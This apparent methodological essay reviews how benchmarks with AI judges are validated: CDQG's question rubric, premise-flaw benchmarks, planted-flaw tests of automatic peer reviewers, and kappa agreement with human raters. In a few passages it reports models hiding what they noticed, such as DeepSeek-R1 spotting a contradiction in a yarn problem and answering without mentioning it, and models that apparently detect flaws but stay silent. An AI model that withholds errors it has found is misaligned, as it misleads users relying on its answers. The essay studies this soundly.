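The following scores apply CDQG's three criteria as literally as possible.

| Criterion | Accepting set | Doubting set |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Coherence | 5 | 5 |
| Diversity | 5 | 3 |

Both sets deal directly with the two numbers and their sum, so both deserve full marks for relevance, and both follow a sensible order. The accepting set goes from a definition to a method, a property and then a use, which is close to the list of aspects in the diversity criterion. Four of the doubting set's five questions are about whether 55 is right and how to find out, so it loses points for narrowness. It scores 13 points to the accepting set's 15, although it is the only set that would help a beginner learn to add.

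A judge could avoid this result by interpreting coherence generously. Under the rubric, the questions should advance a beginner's understanding, and learning the steps to a wrong answer arguably doesn't. A judge might also use its own knowledge that 5 and 6 make 11 to give extra credit for doubt. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with swapped reference answers, judges' own knowledge did override a text they were supposed to follow. But then the reward for doubt would depend on each judge's knowledge and its reading of one phrase. It would probably be least reliable for advanced statements, where the judge may not spot the error either.

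A fourth criterion, whether any of the questions addresses the error, would be more dependable, because the researchers know which detail they altered and can tell the judge what the error is. "Shouldn't that be 11?" would earn credit and "Are there any exceptions?" usually wouldn't.

### The results changed between versions

In the 2024 version of the paper, Javaji and Zhu wrote that probing questions about dubious statements "scored higher in our evaluations". They gave no figures, and the later version omits the claim. If the claim was correct, the judges were rewarding something that none of the three criteria covers. Comparing the scores of question sets with and without a challenge, for the same statements, would show whether it was.

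The rankings for the wrong statements were also unusual in 2024. These models came first:

| Wrong statements in | Relevance | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Chemistry | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |
| Mathematics | Mistral 8x7B | Phi-2 | GPT-4 |

GPT-4 came first in 18 of the 30 rankings for true statements but in only one of these nine. It came last for diversity on the wrong physics statements. These results would follow if GPT-4 had used its questions to doubt the statements, as in the second set about 55, but this is only a guess.

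Another possible explanation for the winners is that judges favour questions like their own. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini and Mistral, the three judges in 2024, together took seven of the nine first places on wrong statements, compared with eight of the 30 on true ones. It is not obvious, though, why judges would favour such questions mainly when the statement is false. The nine rankings are also far from independent, since a model that does well on one criterion tends to do well on the others. The pattern is a reason to rescore the sets with outside judges, but it does not prove bias.

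In the later version, different models rank highest on the wrong statements. The merging model had by then changed from Gemini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which might explain the difference, especially as Gemini had come first in every chemistry ranking when it was also deciding the final scores.

But the number of wrong statements had also risen, and the printed example suggests that one of the three judges had changed too, so the effect of any one change can't be isolated. To measure the effect of the merging model, researchers would need to have Gemini and Claude each merge the same verdicts on the same question sets. If the ranking depended on which model did the merging, it would be a poor guide to how the question-writers handle falsehood.

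### Scoring the detection directly

Other benchmarks avoid the problem with the rubric by scoring whether a model detects the falsehood. They mostly test answers rather than questions, but their designs are still useful. Their scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so they aren't a guide to current systems.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the Premise Critique Bench, a set of 1,200 mathematics problems with planted flaws. It has 100 problems for each combination of four kinds of error and three levels of difficulty. Each problem has three variants: the sound original, the flawed problem, and the flawed problem with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

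In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half. A skein is 364 yards long, so Mariah used 91 yards, but an added sentence gives her amount as 182. DeepSeek-R1 found the contradiction while reasoning and returned to it several times. It then used 182 and gave a total of 364 yards, without telling the user that anything was wrong. This counts as a failure because the model's response has to point out the flaw in the problem.

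The instruction to check made an enormous difference:

| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | Flaws reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

With one extra instruction, o4-mini reported nearly three quarters of the contradictions, so its 4.0% without the instruction doesn't show that it couldn't detect them. Even without the instruction, its responses to flawed versions of the easy problems were 2.36 times as long as its responses to the originals. Li and colleagues suggest that models like this one often detect a flaw but don't mention it.

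CDQG's newcomer prompt discourages checking. If a one-sentence instruction to check can raise the reporting of flaws by 70 percentage points, a role that calls for ignorance could plausibly lower it a lot. CDQG's challenge rates may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the models.

Models were best at noticing two premises that directly contradicted each other, and worst at noticing a mistake in a partial solution they had to continue. They also reported fewer flaws in harder problems. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reported about 48% of the flaws in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest. Li and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, as the judge, and it agreed well with graduate students on a sample of 240 responses.

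Li and colleagues could have used the sound originals to measure a false-alarm rate, but they used them only to compare the length of responses. This omission does less harm here than in CDQG, because a response earns credit only if it identifies the particular flaw and explains it. A model could still invent errors in sound problems, and the reported rates don't measure this.

#### A score that counts false alarms

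*Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did include correct prompts, along with nearly 15,000 flawed ones covering 14 types of error, from spelling mistakes to logical fallacies. In one flawed prompt, the user says that the Spanish district of Ortegal has three municipalities, names one, and asks for the other two. The district has four. GPT-4o listed three without comment, and one was wrong.

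For the evaluation, Zeng and colleagues added an equal proportion of correct prompts from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They then computed an *F1 score*, which combines the share of errors that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. If $H$ is the challenge rate on flawed prompts and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, then with equal numbers of both kinds

$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{1 + H + F}$$

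False alarms now lower the score. In the earlier table, Model A would score 0.46 and Model B 0.57, although both challenge 42% of false statements.

A model that raises the alarm on every prompt has $H = F = 1$, so its F1 score is 2/3, or about 67%. That would have beaten all 13 models at detecting errors without special instructions or examples. The best of them, Claude 3.5, scored 64%, and the average was 47%. A model that caught half of the errors and never raised a false alarm would also score 67%, but it would be far more useful. Benchmarks need to report the two rates separately, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues report sensitivity and invariance separately.

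A low detection score is not always a failing, either. GPT-4o's F1 score was 73% for factual errors but 6.5% for language errors such as misspellings, and most people who misspell a word in a question would rather have an answer than a correction.

Training on examples raised the detection score of one 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, from 51% to 98%. However, GPT-4o wrote the flawed prompts and the correct ones came from a trivia dataset, so a trained model could learn to recognise the style of each source without checking any facts. The unintended clues in SNLI pose the same danger, and making the true and false versions from the same sentence largely avoids it.

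#### Doubt or ignorance?

A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't know, and this can look like doubt. In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tried to distinguish the two by writing 700 multiple-choice questions with false premises that take more than one step to uncover. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The first step is to find the year, 2016, and the second is to find that no Iranian won that class. Three of the options are real wrestlers, and the fourth, "I do not know", counts as correct.

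A model that chose "I do not know" was then asked whether it lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information.

| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Then blamed the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |

GPT-4o's second figure is higher than its first, so the second column is presumably a share of the "I do not know" answers rather than of all 700 questions. In that case, Claude answered "I do not know" and blamed a false premise for only about 11% of the questions (0.46 × 0.23), and GPT-4o for about 6%. The models attributed most of their "I do not know" answers, which had looked like detection, to their own lack of knowledge.

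These accounts are not entirely reliable. A model's explanation of its earlier choice may not describe what produced it. The follow-up also suggests that the question might be false, which could prompt a model to agree. Even so, the models didn't take up that suggestion in most of their explanations.

CDQG could use a similar follow-up: after a model has asked about exceptions to a rule, the researchers could ask whether it believes the rule. For a fair result, they would also have to do this with true statements. Shafiei and colleagues did not include any, so a model that always chose "I do not know" and always blamed the question would get a perfect score on their benchmark.

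The table below compares what constant suspicion would earn under each scoring method.

| Benchmark | Comparison with sound items | Score for a model that doubts everything |
|---|---|---|
| CDQG (challenge rate) | None | 100% |
| Premise Critique Bench | Length of response only | Low, since the response must identify the flaw |
| Mis-prompt (detection) | Equal proportion of correct prompts | About 67% |
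| MultiHoax | None | 100% |

The safest design for a benchmark of question quality would count a question as a challenge only if it addressed the altered detail, and would apply the same test to the unaltered statement.

### Six ways to make a statement false

The "exceptions" question is a poor response to a wrong sum, but it works well for some other falsehoods. *Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six kinds of falsification to build a benchmark of textbook knowledge. The examples here are made up, and the last column gives a question that would expose each error.

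| Kind of falsification | False statement | Question that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting a concept | Plants turn light into chemical energy by respiration. | Isn't that photosynthesis? |
| Reversing cause and effect | Thunder causes lightning. | Why do we see the lightning first? |
| Falsifying a detail | Water boils at 80 °C at sea level. | Is 80 °C the right figure? |
| Moving an event in time | Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1769. | Was Mendeleev alive in 1769? |
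| Creating a logical paradox | All metals are solid at room temperature, including liquid mercury. | How can mercury be both? |
| Changing the scope | All metals are magnetic. | Are there any exceptions? |

A generic question about exceptions exposes the error in the last row, and perhaps the one in the row before it, but does little to expose the errors about thunder or Mendeleev. If a dataset contains many statements whose scope is too wide, a model that always generates a question about exceptions will appear to be good at challenging false statements. Reporting a separate challenge rate for each kind of falsehood would reveal this. It would also separate the paradoxes, which a newcomer can catch, from false dates, which require knowledge of the subject to catch.

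*Encyclo-K* has 21,525 correct statements from textbooks and 21,494 incorrect ones, which the model DeepSeek-R1 made by altering correct ones. DeepSeek-R1 was prompted to keep a professional tone and introduce a definite error, deceptive enough that finding it would take careful thought. In each test item, the model being tested sees 8 to 10 statements and must choose which combination is correct. Because correct and incorrect statements are almost equally common, a model gains nothing by simply doubting every statement.

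This would be a convenient source of paired statements for a benchmark like CDQG, but the human annotators checked only that the statements were complete and in the right format, which required no expertise in the subject. Whether an altered statement is really false therefore depends on DeepSeek-R1. If an alteration left the statement true, a model that accepted it would be right, but the benchmark would count its answer as a missed error. Experts could check a sample, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did for corrupted answers.

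A false statement can also be too deceptive. If the model under test lacks the knowledge to detect the error, its failure to object has little to do with how critically it asks questions. The obvious error in "55" avoids this problem, because all eight of CDQG's models can presumably add 5 and 6.

### Increasing the amount of falsehood

CDQG does not vary how false its false statements are, but researchers can vary the amount of falsehood in a longer text and see how a model's output changes. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, had two small models check 190 claims in each of four languages against articles by professional fact-checkers. Shah removed the sentences that gave away the verdict, then corrupted the rest in four ways at two levels of severity (40% and 70% of the affected sentences).

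For English claims, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 80% with the original evidence to 22% when misleading edits changed details in 40% of the sentences most similar to the claim. At the 70% level, it fell only slightly further, to 17%. Deleting the most relevant sentences did less harm than falsifying them, leaving accuracy at 56% at the 40% level. Adding random sentences generally did the least harm.

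The judges' scores fell much less. They rated the explanations on five criteria, for a total of up to 25 points. When Llama's accuracy dropped from 80% to 17%, the average score from one judge, DeepSeek R1, dropped from 19 to 15.5. Shah suggests that automated judging may underestimate the decline.

But the judges' instructions probably explain part of the gap. The judges read the corrupted evidence and rated how well the model had used it, without checking the claim against anything else. If an edit made the evidence support a false claim, a model that accepted the claim had used its evidence correctly. Three of the five criteria also concern political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, which false evidence does not necessarily affect. A human rater seems to have reacted similarly. Shah scored a small sample of English claims before seeing the judges' scores. Shah's scores fell from 17.7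 to 13.3, a larger drop than DeepSeek R1's on the same sample (19.3 to 15.8) but still modest compared with the fall in accuracy.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because nearly all the claims were false and only a verdict of "refuted" counted as correct. A model that rejected every claim would have shown no drop in accuracy when the evidence was corrupted. Testing true claims with equally corrupted evidence would show whether a model that kept answering "refuted" had detected the edits or would have rejected any claim.

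## Comparing edits that should matter with edits that should not

Damaging a text also changes its wording, and often its length or layout. Judges react to those changes too, so each damaging edit needs a neutral edit of similar size for comparison.

Changes in wording can have a large effect on reviews, in either direction. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave language models 60 submissions to ICLR 2026, each with an AI review, and had them rewrite the papers without running new experiments. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as extra hedging and emphasis, though some added interpretations that the results didn't support. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can prefer a paragraph reworded to anticipate criticism,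 which is no evidence that its claims are better supported. So if a model polishes the surrounding sentences while planting a flaw in a paper, the polish could hide the effect of the flaw.

Some reaction to wording is legitimate. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that clarity is a proper criterion for reviewing a paper. Adding spelling mistakes is therefore a neutral edit only in a test that doesn't assess writing.

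### Breaking the reasoning of 133 papers

Dycke and Gurevych built their study of automatic reviewers, first posted in August 2025, around this comparison. An automatic reviewer is a system that reads a research paper and writes a review of it. They took 133 papers accepted at AI and language-technology conferences and created 391 versions with broken reasoning and 540 with neutral edits.

They treat a paper's reasoning as a chain. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a *finding*, which is what the paper claims to contribute. GPT-4o-mini extracted this chain from each paper, broke one link, and edited the text to match. There were three kinds of damaging edit:

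| Part changed | Original | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech models. | It outperforms all existing models. |
| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy on a mathematics test by 5%. | It also achieves an even greater gain of 7%, which no experiment supports. |
| Result | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907. | The table now gives 0.807. |

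A reviewer can catch these errors by comparing one part of the paper with another, so even someone who doesn't know the field should find them.

The neutral edits switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, added minor language mistakes, or changed the layout. Neutral versions differed from the original by 771 characters on average, and damaged versions by 579. If reviewers had reacted only to the amount of editing, the neutral versions should have changed their reviews more.

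The two sets of edits also differed in other ways, however. The neutral edits changed randomly chosen paragraphs, while the damaging ones targeted the paper's most important finding. Phi-4 made the neutral edits, and a different model made the damaging ones, so any quirk in how one model edits text would appear as a difference between the two conditions.

Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 examples of the damaging edits. They judged that 90.2% harmed the paper's soundness and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal, so about one in five changed more than it needed to. For the neutral edits, one author inspected 10 versions of each of the four types and found that all 40 kept the original meaning. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

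### Three measures and one test

Dycke and Gurevych did not check whether a review mentioned the planted flaw. They reasoned that a reviewer has to weigh many concerns and can't list them all, but that reviews of damaged papers should be more critical on average. They compared the review of each edited version with the review of the original on three measures:

- the number of aspects of the paper's reasoning that the review discusses, which should rise after damage
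- the share of the review's statements that are positive, which should fall
- the overall score, which should also fall

They then fitted a mixed-effects model for each reviewer and each measure. In its simplest form, such a model is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the change in the measure for edited version $j$ of paper $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is 1 for a damaging edit and 0 for a neutral one. The coefficient $\beta_0$ is the average change for neutral edits, and $\beta_1$ is the additional change for damaging ones. The term $u_i$ is shared by all edited versions of paper $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. The model includes $u_i$ because all of a paper's edited versions are compared with the same original review. If that review was unusually harsh, every edit would seem to improve the paper.

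Dycke and Gurevych tested whether $\beta_1$ differs from zero for 12 reviewers, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two systems trained on peer reviews. After correction for the number of tests, no reviewer responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to neutral edits on any measure. Before the correction, 2 of the 36 tests had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance alone would produce (36 × 0.05 = 1.8).

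This still doesn't prove that the reviewers ignored the damage, because Dycke and Gurevych did not decide in advance how small an effect would count as negligible, as an equivalence test requires. To interpret the result, we need to know how large the effects were and whether the study could have detected a real one.

### The simulated reviewer

To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych divided the extra reaction to damage by the ordinary variation in the reaction to neutral edits:

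$$z = \frac{|\text{average change after damage} - \text{average change after neutral edits}|}{\text{standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits}}$$

They computed $z$ for each measure and averaged the three results. Suppose the overall score falls by 0.3 after damage and by 0.1 after neutral edits, and the changes after neutral edits have a standard deviation of 1. Then $z$ for the overall score is 0.2.

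The best system, Reviewer2, had a $z$ of 0.126, so its extra reaction to damage was about an eighth of its ordinary variation. The lowest $z$ was 0.018.

The ranking of the systems means little because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. A reviewer whose reviews became kinder after damage would get credit, and random variation alone produces a value above zero.

The study also included a simulated reviewer with access to the planted flaws. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's reviews of the original papers for each edited version. For damaged versions, it also added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the overall score by a random amount. Its $z$ was 1.702, and its reaction to damage was significant on all three measures.

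Adding one comment and lowering the score produced a detectable change in every measure. Without this positive control, a sceptic could say that the measures were too crude, or that one comment about a flaw would always go undetected in a long review.

The simulated reviewer was a generous control, however, because its reviews barely changed except where they mentioned the flaw. Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of original papers with reviews of neutral versions and measured the overlap in the points they made, where 1 means identical points. The overlap was 0.96 for the simulated reviewer and ranged from 0.27 to 0.57 for the real reviewers. Since $z$ divides by this kind of variation, part of the gap between 1.702 and 0.126 comes from the simulated reviewer's consistency. A tougher control would add the comment about the flaw to a freshly written review of each damaged paper.

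The simulated reviewer also caught every flaw. If it had caught only one in five, its average reaction would have been a fifth as large, and its $z$ about 0.34. Running the simulation at several success rates would show what share of flaws a reviewer has to catch before the study can detect its reaction.

The human check has a weakness too. The annotators' agreement on whether an edit to the text harmed the paper's soundness was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two possible answers, that means they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some edits were ambiguous, such as inserting the word "significant", so a reviewer that doesn't mention one may not have missed anything.

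Dycke and Gurevych also acknowledge that their constructed errors probably differ from the mix of errors in real papers. They did not test human reviewers, who may also do poorly. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

### Newer models find more of the flaws

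The models in that study are now old, and four studies have since used planted errors to test newer ones. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reused 115 of the damaged papers from the original study. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. All four counted how many of the planted errors the reviews identified.

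| Study | Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | AI-Scientist-v2, running on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 | 21% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to review | 27% |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, ordinary prompt | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | The same models, told to cross-check the paper | 22.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, single prompt | 59.8% |
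| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, which checks a paper passage by passage | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71% |

The errors differ between studies, so the rows aren't a ranking. Still, GPT-5.5 found most of the planted flaws in two separate studies, so it is no longer true that automatic reviewers in general fail to detect them. Results on the original damaged papers are much lower, but Fang and colleagues did not report testing GPT-5.5 or a similarly strong model on them.

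None of the four studies included neutral edits or measured a false-alarm rate. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the 10 papers and found 71 planted errors, but nobody checked whether the other comments were right. With about 50 comments per paper, a few could match a planted error by luck, although a comment counts only if it identifies the particular error.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms are common. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and examined 283 comments that users had voted down. They classified 38.5% of these as false positives. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so this isn't the overall false-alarm rate.

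Planted errors can also be unusually easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that its planted contradictions may disrupt the flow of the surrounding text, though the review systems it tested still struggled with them. Deletions are harder to spot. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's study missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. This is worrying for question-writers because curious questions are often about what a text leaves out.

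#### Scoring a flawed design on its own

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether scores respond to broken reasoning. They built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals, each with one version based on a published paper and one with a planted flaw. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Judges had to choose the sounder proposal in each pair twice, once in each order.

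Reversing the order of a pair is a neutral edit, but it strongly affected some judges' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. The newer Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. Guessing would give 25% on this measure.

A second experiment is more relevant to CDQG, whose judges don't see two question sets side by side. Judges scored each proposal alone, from 0 to 100, and Opus 5 favoured the sound version in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So a recent judge's scores do respond to damaged reasoning, but not reliably. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that other models found easy, and human validators estimated that only 86% of the items were valid.

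A neutral edit would help even here. If a judge slightly prefers unedited text, the original might beat a harmlessly reworded version in 55% of pairs, and 55% would then be the fair baseline. The preference could also go the other way. Ebadian and colleagues found that judges sometimes chose a flawed proposal because it was more specific or followed common practice, so the wording of a damaging edit can raise a score that its content should lower.

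### Padding, plain words and off-topic answers

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, compared both kinds of edit using student responses to a test of skills like collaboration, where the quality of the writing isn't supposed to count. The students had read about situations such as a quarrel between two project leaders and had written a few sentences on how to handle them. The scoring system uses GPT-5 models to identify relevant features of a response, and a regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5.

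Walsh and Ivan edited 545 responses and scored them again. In the table, Cohen's *d* is the average change relative to the spread of the scores, so a *d* of −1 means scores fell by about one standard deviation.

| Version of the responses | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | – |
| With a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| With a summary of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
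| With the whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| With a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Reworded to a much lower reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Reworded to a higher reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| With 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Matched with a question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question about another skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

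Adding a summary of the situation made the responses 77% longer and left the average score almost unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for *d* is narrow, from −0.08 to 0.09, or about a tenth of a point either way on the five-point scale. Walsh and Ivan chose the sample size to get intervals this narrow. They also picked responses from across the whole range of scores, so the scores had room to rise or fall.

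The last two rows are swaps, in which the question changes and the response stays the same. A distant swap lowered the score by 1.42 points and a close one by 0.73. A larger drop for the distant swap is what one would expect from a system that takes the question into account. Both drops are far larger than the changes from padding.

Style still had some influence. The average score rose by 0.33 from the lowest reading level (about third grade) to the highest (about thirteenth), more than it fell when the entire response was repeated. The simplest versions were also shorter, so they may have lost some content. Adding the stock sentence raised the average by 0.17, and adding a stock question might similarly raise the score of a question set.

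The off-topic responses were a crude form of damage. Walsh and Ivan did not test subtle flaws, such as an on-topic response that recommends a slightly worse way to settle the quarrel. They also tested only one scoring system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the assessment. The study is a good model for neutral edits, but it provides less evidence about whether the system can tell a good response from a plausible, mediocre one.

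### The same design for questions

In a benchmark like CDQG, the question-writer takes the place of the automatic reviewer, and the statement takes the place of the paper. A paraphrase serves as the neutral edit and an altered fact as the damaging one. Take the statement about cubes:

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| Original | The diagonal of a cube is √3 times the length of a side. |
| Neutral edit | To find a cube's diagonal, multiply the length of a side by √3. |
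| Damaging edit | To find a cube's diagonal, multiply the length of a side by √2. |

The damaging edit starts from the paraphrase, so only the number differs between the last two rows. It also shows why people need to check the edits. The diagonal of a cube's face is √2 times the length of a side, so a reader who takes "diagonal" to mean the face diagonal will find nothing wrong. Specifying the diagonal through the cube's centre removes the ambiguity.

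The model writes questions for all three versions, and readers who don't know which version produced which set count the sets that query the number. For the positive control, the researchers take the question sets for the damaged statements and replace one question in each with something like "Isn't √2 the ratio for the diagonal of a face?" Here are some invented results for several hundred statements treated in this way:

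| Question sets | Sets that query the altered fact | Average relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| For the original | 4% | 4.7 |
| For the neutral edit | 5% | 4.6 |
| For the damaging edit | 30% | 4.6 |
| Positive control | 98% | 4.6 |

The model's response to the altered facts is 30% − 5%, or 25 percentage points. The relevance score stays flat despite this response, and it stays flat even in the positive control, where nearly every set queries the altered fact. The flat score is therefore no evidence that the model overlooked the errors, but a researcher with only the first three rows could easily have concluded from it that the model had.

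A model might also ask the same questions after either edit because those questions would suit almost anything. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers often reuse the same wording for very different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

Testing the judge instead requires a fixed question set and an altered statement that is true, as in a swap test. An example is "The diagonal of a square is √2 times the length of a side." The positive control is a set of questions that all depend on the original fact, such as why the number is √3. The set's relevance score should stay the same when the judge is given the paraphrase and fall when the judge is given the statement about squares.

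## Checking the judge against human ratings

A judge can pass a corruption test and still give the wrong scores. Suppose it gives 4.8 to every undamaged question set and 1 to every damaged one. Its scores fall when they should, but if people would rate the undamaged sets anywhere from 2 to 5, the judge can't rank the models that wrote them. Human ratings of undamaged sets can reveal this problem, but corruption tests miss it because they measure how scores change, not whether the original scores were right.

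Human ratings can't replace the corruption tests, because agreement doesn't show what caused the scores. If people and judges both rate fluent, textbook-like questions highly, they will agree about Phi-2's questions on zeolites, and their agreement will look like evidence of construct validity. Swapping the statement would expose the judge's mistake. The two methods also work well together, as when Sai and colleagues asked people how much to penalize altered texts.

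### Agreement beyond chance

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items the raters agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

For example, suppose a person and a judge each label 100 questions as relevant or irrelevant, and they agree on 80. If each calls 50 questions relevant, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each calls 90 relevant, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is about −0.11. They still agree on 80 questions, but they never agree that a question is irrelevant.

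On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a one-point disagreement counts a quarter as much as a four-point one.

### CDQG's two sets of figures

Javaji and Zhu compared human ratings with the merged scores in both versions of their paper:

| | 2024 version | Published version |
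|---|---|---|
| Human raters | One PhD student | Four graduate raters |
| Sample | 1,320 items | About 1,000 items |
| Merging model | Gemini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Kappa for relevance | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| Kappa for coherence | 0.698 | 0.608 |
| Kappa for diversity | 0.697 | 0.550 |

All three figures are lower in the published version, but the raters, the sample and the merging model all changed, so the decline doesn't show that the judging got worse. The 2024 figures also use linear weights, which usually give a higher kappa on a five-point scale, so the weighting could explain part of the decline if the later figures are unweighted. The 2024 sample used the first 10 statements in each group and the first three of the eight models rather than a random selection. However, the student rated the questions without knowing which model had written them.

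These kappas measure how well people agree with the merged scores, not with one another. A kappa of 0.550 for diversity would be impressive if two people typically reached 0.5, but poor if they typically reached 0.9.

### Different instructions for people and judges

The published version prints the guidelines for the human raters. They use the same three names as the judges' rubric but define them differently:

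| Criterion | What the judges were to score | What the human raters were to score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How directly each question addresses the statement's specific details and concepts | How well the response satisfies the user's instruction |
| Coherence | How well the questions form a line of inquiry that helps a beginner | How logical, well structured and easy to understand the answer is |
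| Diversity | The range of aspects that the questions cover | How varied the vocabulary and sentence structure are |

The difference is largest for diversity. Take these two made-up lists of questions:

- "What are zeolites made of?", "What are zeolites used for?", "What are zeolites bad at?"
- "What are zeolites used for?", "Which industries rely on these minerals?", "Could you name some practical applications?"

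The first list should score higher under the judges' definition because it covers three aspects, though in nearly identical wording. The second should score higher under the human raters' definition because its wording varies, though it covers only one aspect.

Three things could explain why people and judges reached a kappa of 0.550 despite their different instructions. The raters may have ignored the guidelines and scored the range of ideas, as the word "diversity" suggests. Varied wording and varied ideas may have gone together in the sample, as they do when a set repeats the same question almost word for word. Or both people and judges may have formed one overall impression and based all three scores on it. Only the first explanation would support the judges' diversity score, and the kappa doesn't show which one is correct. We also can't treat the disagreements as the judges' errors,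 because even a judge who scored the range of ideas perfectly would disagree with a rater who scored vocabulary perfectly.

A useful check would be to compare the human diversity scores with all three of the judges' scores. If the human scores matched the judges' relevance scores as closely as their diversity scores, overall impressions would be the most likely explanation for the agreement.

The mismatch over relevance matters more for Phi-2. The instruction was to list five questions that would help a newcomer learn about the statement. Phi-2's questions about zeolites do that, so a rater who followed the guidelines could reasonably give them a 5, however generic they are. Agreement with such a rater can't show that the judge detects generic questions.

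Javaji and Zhu's printed example shows how the two sets of instructions can lead to different scores. For Llama 2's questions about organic chemistry, the human scores were 3 for all three criteria, while the merged scores were 4.5, 4 and 4. The printed list is one question short, and under the human guidelines, a response that misses a key part of the instruction gets a 3 for relevance. The judges' rubric has no such rule, so the human rater and the judges may each have scored correctly by their own standards. The human rater may also have been stricter.

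A constant gap of this kind would lower kappa without changing the ranking of the models, so the average gap and the rank correlation are also worth reporting.

### How bad items raise agreement

Suppose a person and a judge rate 100 ordinary question sets. Each gives half of them a 4 and half a 5, but they agree on only 50 sets, exactly what chance would produce. Kappa is 0. Now add 100 sets full of questions about fruit and the capital of France, and let both raters give every one of them a 1. (These numbers are invented.)

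| Sample | Exact agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary sets | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| The same sets plus 100 grossly bad ones | 75% | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The raters still do not agree on which ordinary sets are better. Kappa rose because they agree on which sets are sensible and which are nonsense, an easy distinction that the mixed sample includes. Weighted kappa rose even more because confusing a 4 with a 5 is minor compared with confusing a 1 with a 5, which the mixed sample makes possible.

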